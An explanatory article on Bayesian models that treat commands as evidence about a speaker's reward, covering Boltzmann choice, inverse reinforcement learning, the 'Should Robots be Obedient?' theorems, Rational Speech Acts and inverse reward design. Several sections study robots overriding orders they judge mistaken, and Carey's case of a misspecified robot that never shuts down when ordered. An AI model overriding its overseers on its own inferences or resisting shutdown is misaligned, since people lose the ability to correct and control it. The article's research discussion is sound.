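# Commands as evidence about reward: Bayesian models of instruction

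## The idea, and the concepts it needs

In Bayesian models of instruction, which come from robotics, machine learning and cognitive science, an agent treats a person's command as evidence about what that person wants. A command here is any utterance that tells an agent what to do or not to do. In the more familiar approach, the agent works out which behaviour the command describes and carries it out. The two approaches can lead to different behaviour when the command leaves something unspecified or when the speaker has asked for the wrong thing.

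*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person laying a dinner table who has put out three plates and asks a household robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot can follow the words literally, but they give no number, so two of each would satisfy them, and so would the whole drawer. It can infer the goal, which is probably a table laid for three, and bring three forks and three knives. Or it can ask how many, which takes the speaker a moment but is worthwhile if a fourth guest may be coming.

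Bayesian models of instruction treat a command as data and the speaker's objective as a hidden variable that helped to produce it. The agent acts on its posterior, the probabilities it assigns to the candidate objectives after hearing the command. It will usually still do what it was told, because the objective best supported by "get the forks" is usually one that getting the forks serves. But because the agent chooses its actions by estimating what the speaker wants, it can decide to bring three forks even when the command gave no number. It can also calculate that it is too uncertain to act without first asking a question.

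### States, actions and rewards

The terms used in these models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act, step by step, to get a numerical reward. Each term can be illustrated with the dinner table example.

- A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the model needs: three plates on the table, the cutlery in a closed drawer.
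- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state: open the drawer.
- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state: if the drawer is closed, open it; if it is open and a plate has no fork, take a fork.
- A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions: the robot crosses the kitchen, opens the drawer, takes out three forks and lays them down.
- A *reward function* assigns a number to states, actions or whole trajectories according to how well they serve the speaker's objective: a high number for a trajectory that ends with a fork and a knife beside every plate, a slightly lower one if the robot dawdles.
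- A *Q-value* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts as well as possible afterwards: opening the drawer earns nothing in itself, but its Q-value is high because the forks are inside.

Of these, the reward function is the one that carries over to a new setting. In a different kitchen the robot needs a different policy because the drawer is somewhere else, but what counts as a well-laid table stays the same. Given a reward function and a model of how actions change the state, planning software can work out the new policy. This is one reason for the agent to try to learn the objective from a command, rather than the behaviour.

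### How a choice becomes evidence

The agent starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each objective before the command arrives. If there are three plates on the table, serving dinner for three has a high prior and taking an inventory of the crockery has a low one. The objectives with a prior above zero make up the *hypothesis space*. An objective outside it stays at zero whatever the speaker says, so the agent can't infer an objective that the designer left out.

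The *likelihood* is the probability that the speaker would have given this command if a particular objective were hers. Somebody serving roast meat is quite likely to ask for forks and knives; somebody serving soup is not. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the *posterior*. With r for a reward function and u for the utterance, Bayes' rule reads:

P(r | u) ∝ P(u | r) · P(r)

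The request raises the probability of roast for three and lowers that of soup for three. The agent can then average each available action's Q-values over the candidate objectives, weighting each objective by its posterior probability, and take the action with the highest average.

Most of the difficulty sits in the likelihood, because it demands a model of the speaker. A perfectly rational speaker would always pick the command that served her best, and a single slip of the tongue would then rule out her real objective for good. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, also called softmax, which makes better options more probable without making worse ones impossible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that covers speech:

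P(u | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(u))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(u′)))

The sum runs over every utterance u′ in the *choice set*, the alternatives the speaker is assumed to have chosen from. The function ψ turns an utterance into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The parameter β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly the probability of a choice rises with its reward. At β = 0 the speaker picks at random, so her words carry no information about her objective. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. In the limit, a command acts as a hard constraint that eliminates every objective under which some other utterance would have done better.

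Between the extremes, the odds of choosing one option over another are the exponential of β times the difference in their rewards. A speaker who wants forks will sometimes say "spoons", and she will make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than trivial ones. An agent using this model can therefore discount an odd command without ignoring it. Whether people err in this pattern is an empirical question. Jeon and colleagues note that the Boltzmann rule is widespread in psychology and economics. They also derive it from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward. The rule is the distribution that assumes least beyond that, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

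*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by β where Jeon and colleagues multiply by it, so a large β in that paper means an erratic speaker. Below, a higher β means a more reliable speaker.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, and what speech changes

Researchers first applied this machinery to demonstrations. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward function, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for the reward function that explains observed behaviour, typically that of a person who knows the task. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice of one trajectory from all those the demonstrator could have shown. Early methods searched for a reward function under which the chosen trajectory scored at least as well as every alternative. Bayesian IRL keeps a full distribution over reward functions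 and updates it with the Boltzmann rule. A persistent problem is that many reward functions fit the same few demonstrations. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out that a demonstration shows a robot how to do a task but not which features of it matter, so a model trained on little data relies on irrelevant details. They add language, which can narrow the set of reward functions that fit.

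A reward function can score a demonstration directly because a demonstration is a trajectory, but a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go over the water." The model therefore needs a *grounding*, a mapping ψ from an utterance to the behaviours that satisfy it, and it scores those behaviours instead of the words. The choice set also changes, because the alternatives to a sentence are other sentences. Nobody lists these, so the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess will lead to a wrong inference about the reward.

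Physical actions and instructions also take effect differently. Carrying a fork to the table moves it directly, while the effect of asking for one depends on how the listener interprets the request. A speaker who knows this will choose her words with the listener in mind, and models differ considerably in how much of this reasoning they represent.

### What a command means and what it shows

Two questions about a command are easily confused: which behaviours would count as carrying it out, and what the speaker's decision to give it shows about her objective. In the formula above, the grounding ψ specifies which behaviours count, while the Boltzmann rule and the prior determine what can be inferred about the objective. A robot that knows which objects "the forks" refers to may still not know whether the speaker is laying a table or emptying a drawer.

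An agent can have a good idea of what it has been told to do but a poor idea of what the person wants, or the reverse. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child in a self-driving car who turns on the manual driving mode by accident. The instruction to the car is clear, but it is close to worthless as evidence of what the owner wants. *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, by Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, contains an example of the reverse. One of the untrained volunteers who wrote commands for a robotic forklift typed "Load the forklift onto the trailer". The researchers class the command as nonsensical, and taken literally it is, but anyone who knows what forklifts are for can guess that the writer wanted something else loaded onto the trailer.

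### From "Do What I Mean" to models of the speaker

People wanted machines that act on intent long before the Bayesian models. At Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Warren Teitelman wrote an error-correcting package for the programming language Lisp and named it DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". He described it in a paper for the 1969 NATO software engineering conference, published in 1970. The software may date from 1968, the year given in Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*, though Teitelman's 2008 recollection, *History of Interlisp*, gives 1970. He wrote it because a Fortran compiler had once rejected his program with a message that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He thought that if the compiler could recognize the word he meant, it should have accepted it and continued compiling.

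When a Lisp program called a function that did not exist, the system handed the problem to DWIM. DWIM searched a list of functions that this user often called for a close match, allowing for common typing errors such as doubled or transposed letters. If its confidence in the match was above a level that the user could set, DWIM made the correction and carried on. If its confidence was below a second, lower level, it printed a question (did PRTYPNT mean PRETTYPRINT?) and waited. In between, it announced the correction, paused for about a second, and went ahead unless the user objected. In hindsight, the list of often-used functions looks like a rough prior and the catalogue of typing errors like a rough likelihood, although the program computed a distance between words rather than probabilities. The later manual page, Interlisp's *DWIM*, adds that the package also considered what the user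 had recently been doing and which mistakes she had been making.

Despite its name, DWIM answered only the first of the two questions. Teitelman designed it to correct errors that another Lisp programmer could fix without knowing what the program was for, so it recovered the expression the user had meant to type but did not represent her purpose in typing it. It also ran only when the literal input failed, so a request for forks that could be executed successfully in several ways would never have triggered it.

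In 2011, Tellex and colleagues applied probability to spoken-style commands, treating following an instruction as inferring the most likely sequence of robot states given the words. Their system breaks a sentence such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck" into nested clauses and builds a graph in which each clause has a variable for the object, place, path or event it refers to. It then searches for the assignment that best fits the words. To collect training data, they showed 45 people videos from a set of 22 of a simulated forklift at work, and asked for the command that would get an expert operator to do the same. All the uncertainty in the model is about what the words refer to, and it has no variable for why the person giving the command wants the pallet moved.

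Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, mapped commands to reward functions instead. They paired sentences with demonstrations, used IRL to recover a reward function from each demonstration, and then estimated how probable each word was under each reward function. Given a new command, their agent picked the reward function that made the words most probable and followed the best policy for it. The trial used only six training sentences and two tasks, in a grid of coloured rooms with toys to push around. The agent correctly followed "Go to green room", but when told "Go with the star to green", it went to the green room without the star, because the word "go" counted too strongly towards the task of simply going there. The inference has the form of Bayes' rule, but its likelihood is a table of word frequencies and doesn't model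 how a person chooses what to say.

*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) explains that earlier systems translated a command into a sequence of robot actions, which often suits only the situation it was made for. Its learned model instead translates the command into a reward function and leaves the robot to plan its own actions. This model carried over to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions. The reward function encodes only the task that the command names, not the speaker's wider preferences.

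Models that include the speaker in the likelihood date mostly from 2017 onwards. Jeon and colleagues treat an utterance as one choice among alternatives, just like a demonstration or a press of the off switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine a person's words with her actions, using a large language model to score how likely the words are under each plan she might have. Milli and colleagues' 2017 model is the simplest. An order in it names one of the actions open to the robot, so its meaning is never in doubt, and the robot only has to infer what the order implies about the person who gave it.

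## Orders as noisy choices of an action

In the model of Milli and colleagues, every order names an available action, so the choice set is the list of actions. The designer doesn't have to guess at it, as she would for an utterance that names no action. After each order, the robot decides whether to obey or to take a different action that seems to serve the speaker better.

### The supervision POMDP

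Milli and colleagues call the setting a *supervision POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. Here the robot sees the state of the world but not the parameters of the human's reward function. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it chooses. Both receive the same reward. The human knows what she wants but may order the wrong action. The robot starts with a prior over what she might want and updates it only from her orders.

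Rewards are linear. A vector φ(s, a) lists the *features* of taking action a in state s, such as the time it takes or the noise it makes, and a vector θ holds the weight the human attaches to each feature. The reward is the weighted sum:

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Somebody with a sleeping baby puts a large negative weight on noise. The robot knows the features of every action, so it only has to infer the weights θ.

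The human's orders follow the Boltzmann rule. With o for the order, and a sum that runs over every available action a:

P(o | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, o; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used the same exponential form for demonstrations, with a parameter for confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The β in the 2017 paper is a temperature, the reciprocal of the β in this formula.

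In the full problem, the robot's action affects the next state, and therefore which orders it will hear. The robot might gain by steering towards situations in which an order would be especially informative. Milli and colleagues avoid this complication by reducing the problem to a repeated game in which each state is independent of the previous state and the robot's actions. An action then has no later consequences, so its Q-value is its immediate reward, and the robot's best policy is to choose the best action for the current round. Their theorems and simulations concern this repeated game.

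### A worked example

Suppose a robot is helping to lay several tables for the same dinner. At each table it can fetch forks (action a) or spoons (action b). If the dinner is roast, a has a reward of 1 and b has a reward of 0. If it is soup, the rewards are reversed. The robot thinks roast and soup are equally likely, and β = 1.

If the dinner is roast, the human orders forks with probability e/(e + 1), which is 0.731, and orders spoons by mistake with probability 0.269. If it is soup, the two numbers swap. Each order for forks therefore multiplies the odds on roast by e, and each order for spoons divides them by e. The human orders a, a and then b:

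| Table | Order | Probability of roast | Expected reward of a | Expected reward of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | a | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 3 | b | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

At the third table, the robot fetches forks even though the human has just asked for spoons. The order for spoons lowers the probability of roast from 0.881 to 0.731, but it cancels only one of the two earlier orders for forks.

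The calculation assumes that the human's wish has not changed between the tables. In the supervision POMDP θ is fixed, and Ramachandran and Amir likewise assume that an expert's way of choosing stays the same over time, which lets them multiply the probabilities of her separate actions. Without that assumption, an order for spoons could be a slip or a sign that the cook has switched to soup. If the dinner in the same example can change from one table to the next with some fixed probability, the robot should fetch spoons at the third table once that probability is above about 16 per cent. A robot that does not model such changes will treat a change of mind as a mistake, and the longer the human has been consistent, the more new orders it will take to convince it.

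### What the robot gains by disobeying

Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot does what the human ordered, and the *autonomy advantage* as the expected reward of the robot's action minus the expected reward of the ordered one. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the best policy acts on the *posterior mean*, the average of all candidate weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. Because the reward is linear, an action's expected reward, given the orders so far, equals its features multiplied by the average weights. The robot can therefore rank the actions knowing only that average, and it takes the one with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of the available actions, so the robot's choice can't have a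 lower expected reward than obeying, and the autonomy advantage is never negative. Ramachandran and Amir had proved a counterpart for problems in which actions do have later consequences, showing that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function has the smallest expected loss.

The guarantee holds only on average, so the robot can still overrule a correct order. At the third table in the example, a robot that follows the majority of the three orders serves the right cutlery 82.2 per cent of the time, averaged over all possible sequences of orders. A robot that always obeys the latest order is right 73.1 per cent of the time, so the autonomy advantage at that table is 0.091. The majority-following robot disobeys in about a fifth of cases, and in 27 per cent of those the human's order was correct.

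The expectations are also the robot's own, so they match average outcomes only if its prior, its features and its model of the human are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection to Theorem 1, using a modified supervision POMDP to show that a robot with the wrong reward model or the wrong prior can lower the reward by departing from orders. The proof still holds, but a designer can rely on the theorem only to the extent that the robot's model is correct.

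If a robot's estimate settles on the true θ as orders accumulate, the robot eventually takes the best action every time, so it obeys an order exactly when that order is the best action (Theorem 2). An erratic human leaves the robot more room to improve on her orders, but those orders are weaker evidence, so the robot learns more slowly. If β in the dinner example falls from 1 to 0.5, the human orders the right cutlery only 62 per cent of the time. The robot's advantage at the third table then falls from 0.091 to 0.058, but the advantage it eventually reaches rises from 0.269 to 0.378.

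By Theorem 3, the posterior-mean robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is, every order she gives is the best action under her true objective, so the robot can discard all weights under which any of her orders, including the latest, would not be best. The latest order is then best under every remaining set of weights, and therefore under their average. Conversely, if the robot always obeys, its advantage is always zero. The advantage also converges to the largest possible value, provided the prior does not exclude the true weights, so that value must be zero too, and the human's orders leave no room for improvement. A robot may still obey a fallible human for a long run of orders, as it would if she asked for forks at every table.

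### The first order

A robot may do something dangerous after one order even if it will behave well after a thousand. Milli and colleagues therefore ask which robots reliably follow the first order they receive.

A robot that estimates θ and then acts on the estimate will not follow some orders. An order is *undominated* if at least one set of weights makes it the best available action. For example, suppose three actions have two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights sum to a positive number, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot told to take it will conclude that the human made a mistake, whatever it believes about her. If each action is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its features, the undominated actions are the corners of the smallest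 convex shape that encloses all the points.

Whether a robot follows an undominated first order depends on how it estimates the reward weights. The posterior mean takes a lot of computation in complex environments, so Milli and colleagues also consider two estimates that take less. The *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate is the single set of weights with the highest posterior probability. The *maximum likelihood* estimate is the set of weights that makes the human's orders most probable, ignoring the prior.

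By Theorem 4, the maximum-likelihood robot follows any undominated first order. Because the order is undominated, some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Multiplying those weights by a large number widens the reward gap between that action and the rest, so under the Boltzmann rule the human becomes almost certain to order it. The probability approaches one but never reaches it, so no maximum exists. But if the designer caps the weights at a large enough size, the best estimate gives the order a probability above one half. The most probable order is always the one with the highest reward, so the robot takes the ordered action. The maximum-likelihood robot therefore follows the first order whenever some other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would.

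The other two estimates carry no such guarantee because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. If the robot in the dinner example starts with a 0.8 probability of roast and the first order is for spoons, the probability of roast falls only to 0.595, so the robot still fetches forks. The MAP robot may also disobey an order that the posterior-mean robot obeys. Suppose that after an order for b, one objective under which a is better has probability 0.4, and two objectives under which b is better by the same margin have probability 0.3 each. The MAP robot does a because it acts on the single most probable objective, while the posterior-mean robot does b because b is better with probability 0.6 and the margins are equal.

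In the dinner example, a single order for spoons would overturn the prior of 0.8 if the human were more reliable, with β = 2 instead of 1. But greater reliability doesn't always help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a human and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. The human gives no orders, and the robot learns her goal from her moves by the same Boltzmann rule. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move towards the shape she wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves towards the other shape. Even a perfect builder who wanted the other shape would make that move half the time, so seeing it can at most double the odds on the shape she wants. If the robot's prior for that shape is below one third, one such move will not persuade it, however reliable it takes her to be, and it completes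 the wrong structure. Ties between actions would limit the evidence from an order in the same way. The paper avoids this limit by having the robot assume that the human chose her move partly to inform it.

Researchers disagree about whether the mean or the MAP estimate better represents a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because posteriors over reward functions usually have several separate peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's objection that the mean averages over many reward functions that don't fit the observed behaviour, and that the resulting policy may be inconsistent with what the expert did. This inconsistency is a serious fault in a robot meant to copy an expert. It matters less in the order model, where the robot can improve on the human's mistakes only by departing from her orders,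 and where acting on the posterior mean provably maximizes expected reward if the model is right.

### Misjudging the speaker's reliability

The robot also needs a value for β, and the designer will rarely know the right one. Theorem 5 shows that the maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever value she picks, because β and the weights θ appear in the likelihood only as a product. If she assumes a β twice as high as the true one, the estimated weights are half as large, and halving every weight doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The argument requires the hypothesis space to contain the rescaled weights, so any limit on their size must be loose enough to include them. Milli and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why maximum entropy IRL, a popular method that amounts to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, works well in practice.

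The posterior-mean robot is not protected in this way, because its prior includes expectations about the size of the weights. If its prior for roast is 0.8 and the first order is for spoons, it fetches forks when it assumes β = 1 and spoons when it assumes β = 2.

The difference matters most while data are scarce. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) show that if a learner uses the Boltzmann rule and its only error is a wrong β, unlimited data would still lead it to a reward function that ranks all policies as the true one does. They prove that any other error in the model of behaviour can make this ranking wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the same result in a longer treatment.

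With limited data, setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped the robot, in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The robot acted on the posterior mean. When the simulated people were very erratic, a robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that had first estimated β from feedback on a known reward function. The robot that estimated β did about as well as one that had the true value. Assuming too low a β did comparatively little harm. Overestimating β is worse because each poor choice shrinks the likelihood of the person's true objective exponentially with the assumed β. In the dinner example, one mistaken order for spoons multiplies the odds on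 roast by e to the power −β.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who can't estimate β well should err on the low side. They did not test orders, though, and a low β has a drawback there. It makes a posterior-mean robot update slowly, so the robot's prior is more likely to outweigh the first few orders it receives.

### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues ran simulations to see how a maximum-likelihood robot behaves over time. In each episode they drew the human's weights at random from a normal distribution, and in each round they drew ten new features for each of ten actions in the same way. The temperature was 2, which is a β of 0.5 in the notation used here. A typical gap between two actions then makes the human several times more likely to order the better one, but mistakes are common. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage eventually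 reached the maximum possible. Its obedience fell until it followed only optimal orders. The simulated human made mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann rule prescribes, so the simulations don't test whether real people do.

The researchers then gave the robot incorrect lists of features. When the list included extra features that didn't affect the human's reward, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list. Its advantage was still positive and eventually reached the maximum, because the robot could learn to give the irrelevant features a weight of zero. When the list was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

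Suppose a human sends the robot the long way round because the short way passes the nursery, and the robot's features include distance but not noise. The robot can find no reason for the order, so it attributes it to error and takes the short way. Each added feature gives the robot another possible reason for an order it would otherwise dismiss. If ten possible orders are random points in ten dimensions, they are all corners of the shape that encloses them. All ten are therefore undominated, and a robot with all ten features can explain any first order. With only one feature, the points lie on a line and only the two at the ends are undominated. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features, although the robot then has more weights to learn.

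Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to test whether it is missing features. During a burn-in period, the robot obeys every order and works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had heard. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should agree with nearly all of these orders, because it follows any undominated first order and dominated orders should be rare. If the robot agrees with too few, it concludes that its features are wrong and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. With a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and just as well when none were. The test depends on Theorem 4, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for the posterior-mean robot.

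The test catches large gaps better than small ones. Ten random points in nine dimensions are still all corners, so in the simulated setting a robot that lacked one of the ten features would agree with every order and pass. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes an alternative in which the robot estimates β separately for each human input and learns little from inputs that none of its objectives explain well. Here too, a missing feature can look like slight noise.

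Carey constructs a case that the burn-in test cannot detect. In every round the human chooses between a good action and a bad one, but the robot's model of the world represents both as a single action. Whenever the robot decides to take that action, it performs the bad one. The human orders the good action each time, which the robot counts as a perfect prediction, so the burn-in period ends with no sign of trouble. From then on the robot performs the bad action in every round. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will never do so, even though it will record every order as obeyed.

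## Utterances as choices from a set of alternatives

In the order model, an order's reward is the reward of the action it names. But an instruction such as "Do not go into the water" does not name an action to take. A robot can comply by standing still, walking round the lake or going home, and the speaker may care very much which it does. The designer therefore has to decide what the reward of such a sentence is before applying the Boltzmann rule to it.

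### The reward of a sentence

Jeon and colleagues give an answer that covers speech along with many other kinds of human behaviour. They call it *reward-rational implicit choice*, because they treat each kind of behaviour as a Boltzmann choice, even when the person never saw a list of options. In the simple form of the rule given earlier, the grounding ψ sends each utterance to a single behaviour. More generally, it sends the utterance to a probability distribution over trajectories, and the reward of the utterance is the average reward of those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. The likelihood is the same as before, with this average, written r̄(u), in place of r(ψ(u)), and the posterior again follows from Bayes' rule. In the limit of a very large β, where a command acts as a hard constraint, the robot keeps only the reward functions for which:

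r̄(u) ≥ r̄(u′) for every u′ in the choice set

If rewards are weighted sums of features, each constraint cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and discards everything on one side.

For language, the choice set consists of the utterances that make sense in the setting. Jeon and colleagues ground an utterance to the uniform distribution over all trajectories consistent with it, though other distributions are possible. "Avoid the rug", for example, grounds to an even mixture of every path that stays off the rug. The model takes as given which trajectories are consistent with a sentence, a problem that Tellex and colleagues worked on.

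Jeon and colleagues fit much of the earlier work on reward learning into the same form:

| What the person does | Choice set | What her choice grounds to |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The one she prefers |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she shows |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot stops and stays where it is |
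| Punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | The trajectory she expected instead |
| Says something | Every utterance that fits the setting | An even mixture of the consistent trajectories |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would lead to that state |

The last row covers cases where nobody meant to communicate. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to the door and has no footprints on it, people have probably been walking round it, so the robot should go round it too.

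### Keeping out of the water

Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot told "Do not go into the water" would be wrong to stand still, even though standing still obeys the command, because a speaker who wanted it to do nothing would have said so.

Suppose the robot can stay where it is, walk round the lake or swim across. Objective 1 gives these trajectories rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so the speaker wants the robot to stay. Objective 2 gives them 0, 1 and −1, so she wants it on the other side and dry. She can say "stay", "no water" (which allows staying or walking) or "cross" (which allows walking or swimming). With β = 2, the model predicts:

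| Utterance | r̄ under objective 1 | Probability under objective 1 | r̄ under objective 2 | Probability under objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 1 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.212 |
| "no water" | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.576 |
| "cross" | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.212 |

If the objectives are equally likely beforehand, hearing "no water" raises the probability of objective 2 to 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.245), or about 0.70. Walking then has an expected reward of 0.70, staying 0.30 and swimming −0.70, so the robot walks round the lake.

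"No water" has the same average reward, 0.5, under both objectives, so all the evidence comes from the utterances the speaker passed over. Under objective 1, "stay" was a much better option. Without "stay" in the choice set, "no water" would have a probability of 0.731 under either objective, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

The result also depends on how the designer divides up behaviour. If the designer counts walking round the lake to the left and to the right as two trajectories rather than one, the uniform distribution gives more weight to walking. The probability of objective 2 after "no water" then rises from 0.70 to 0.75, although the speaker and her words are the same.

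### Rational Speech Acts

Jeon and colleagues claim that their model of language is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. Cognitive scientists use RSA to explain how listeners infer more from an utterance than its literal content. For example, if a speaker says "I ate some of the cookies", most listeners conclude that a few are left. The sentence would also be true if she had eaten them all, but in that case she could have said "all".

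RSA builds this inference out of three imagined people:

- The *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning of the words. He rules out every state of the world in which the utterance is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest as they were.
- The *speaker* knows the true state w and chooses her words with the literal listener in mind. She picks u with a probability proportional to exp(β · log P(w | u)), where P(w | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to the true state after hearing u. The more informative the utterance, the more likely she is to use it.
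- The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker and asks which state would have led her to say what she said.

Suppose that β = 1 and that the speaker is equally likely to have eaten all the cookies or only some of them. The literal listener gives each state a probability of one half if he hears "some", and is certain she ate them all if he hears "all". A speaker who has eaten everything therefore gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of ½, so she says "some" a third of the time. A speaker who has left a few can't truthfully say "all", so she always says "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives a probability of 1 / (1 + ⅓), or 0.75, to there being cookies left.

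### Informative speakers and helpful speakers

The model of Jeon and colleagues has the same three layers as RSA. The uniform grounding corresponds to the literal listener, the Boltzmann rule to the speaker, and the posterior over reward functions to the pragmatic listener. But their speaker chooses utterances to get the listener to act well, rather than to give the listener accurate beliefs as in standard RSA.

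The RSA speaker and the reward-maximising speaker are most alike when the speaker wants exactly one trajectory, worth 1, and all the others are worth 0. The average reward of an utterance is then the fraction of the trajectories consistent with it that she wants, which is also the probability a literal listener would give to the trajectory she has in mind. The reward-maximising speaker maximises this number and the RSA speaker maximises its logarithm, so they rank the utterances in the same order, and as β grows both settle on the most specific true one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the RSA speaker never uses an utterance that excludes the trajectory she has in mind, but at moderate values of β the reward-maximising speaker occasionally does. In the water example, a reward-maximising speaker with objective 2 says "stay" 21 per cent of the time.

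When outcomes can be better or worse by degrees, the two models even rank the utterances differently. An RSA speaker who is thinking of the walk round the lake finds "no water" and "cross" equally good, because each leaves two trajectories open. A speaker who cares about reward prefers "no water", because a robot told to cross might swim. With β = 2 and equal priors over the trajectories, the RSA listener gives walking a probability of 0.71 after "no water", which is close to the reward model's 0.70 only by coincidence. If swimming lowered the speaker's reward by 10 instead of 1, the reward model's figure would rise to 0.75 and the RSA figure would not change.

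Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compared an informative speaker with a reward-maximising one in simulation. The listener had to choose one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the speaker could send one message, true or false, about the value of one feature. The two speakers behaved identically when only one object was worth anything, as in standard reference games. When every object had some value, the informative speaker always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. The reward-maximising speaker told the truth only 36 per cent of the time, mostly exaggerating features that mattered to the choice at hand, and the listener earned 1.28. When the researchers tested the listener's resulting beliefs on all the other sets of objects, he earned slightly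 less after hearing the reward-maximising speaker (0.52) than after hearing the informative one (0.54).

The claim of equivalence holds for the layered structure and for the special case of the reference game in these simulations, but not for the standard RSA speaker in general. If RSA is defined to allow any utility function, it includes the reward model. The difference affects how far a robot should believe what it hears. A robot that assumes an informative speaker will take "that mushroom is deadly" as a fact about the mushroom. If it assumes a helpful speaker instead, it has to allow that she may only want to stop it from picking the mushroom. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) later applied the helpful-speaker model outside robotics, to answers to "why?" questions, which the speaker chooses for the decisions they will lead the listener to make.

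### A written reward function as evidence

Programming a reward function into a robot is also a way of telling it what to do, and a far more exact one than speech. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the robot should treat even this function as evidence about what the programmer wants. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that does this in the places she has in mind. None of them contains lava, so her function gives lava no weight, and a robot that maximises it will drive through any lava in its way.

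Their remedy assumes that Alice was likely to write a reward function to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true objective, in the environment she was designing for. With r̃ for the function she wrote, r for her true objective and M for that environment, the likelihood is:

P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M)

Writing a reward function is again a choice with a grounding. According to a follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot can make the inference only if it knows the function Alice wrote, the set she chose it from, and how a robot would behave under each function in that set.

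There was no lava in M, so a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one Alice wrote. The likelihood is the same for objectives that differ only over lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change from its prior. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike, the average weight is zero, and a robot acting on the posterior mean would still drive through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which steers away from states whose reward is very uncertain. In their grid-world tests, the robot goes round the lava. In another test, two sensors that always agreed during design disagree about some cells. Alice's function happens to rely on only one of them, but the robot heads for a target that both sensors detect.

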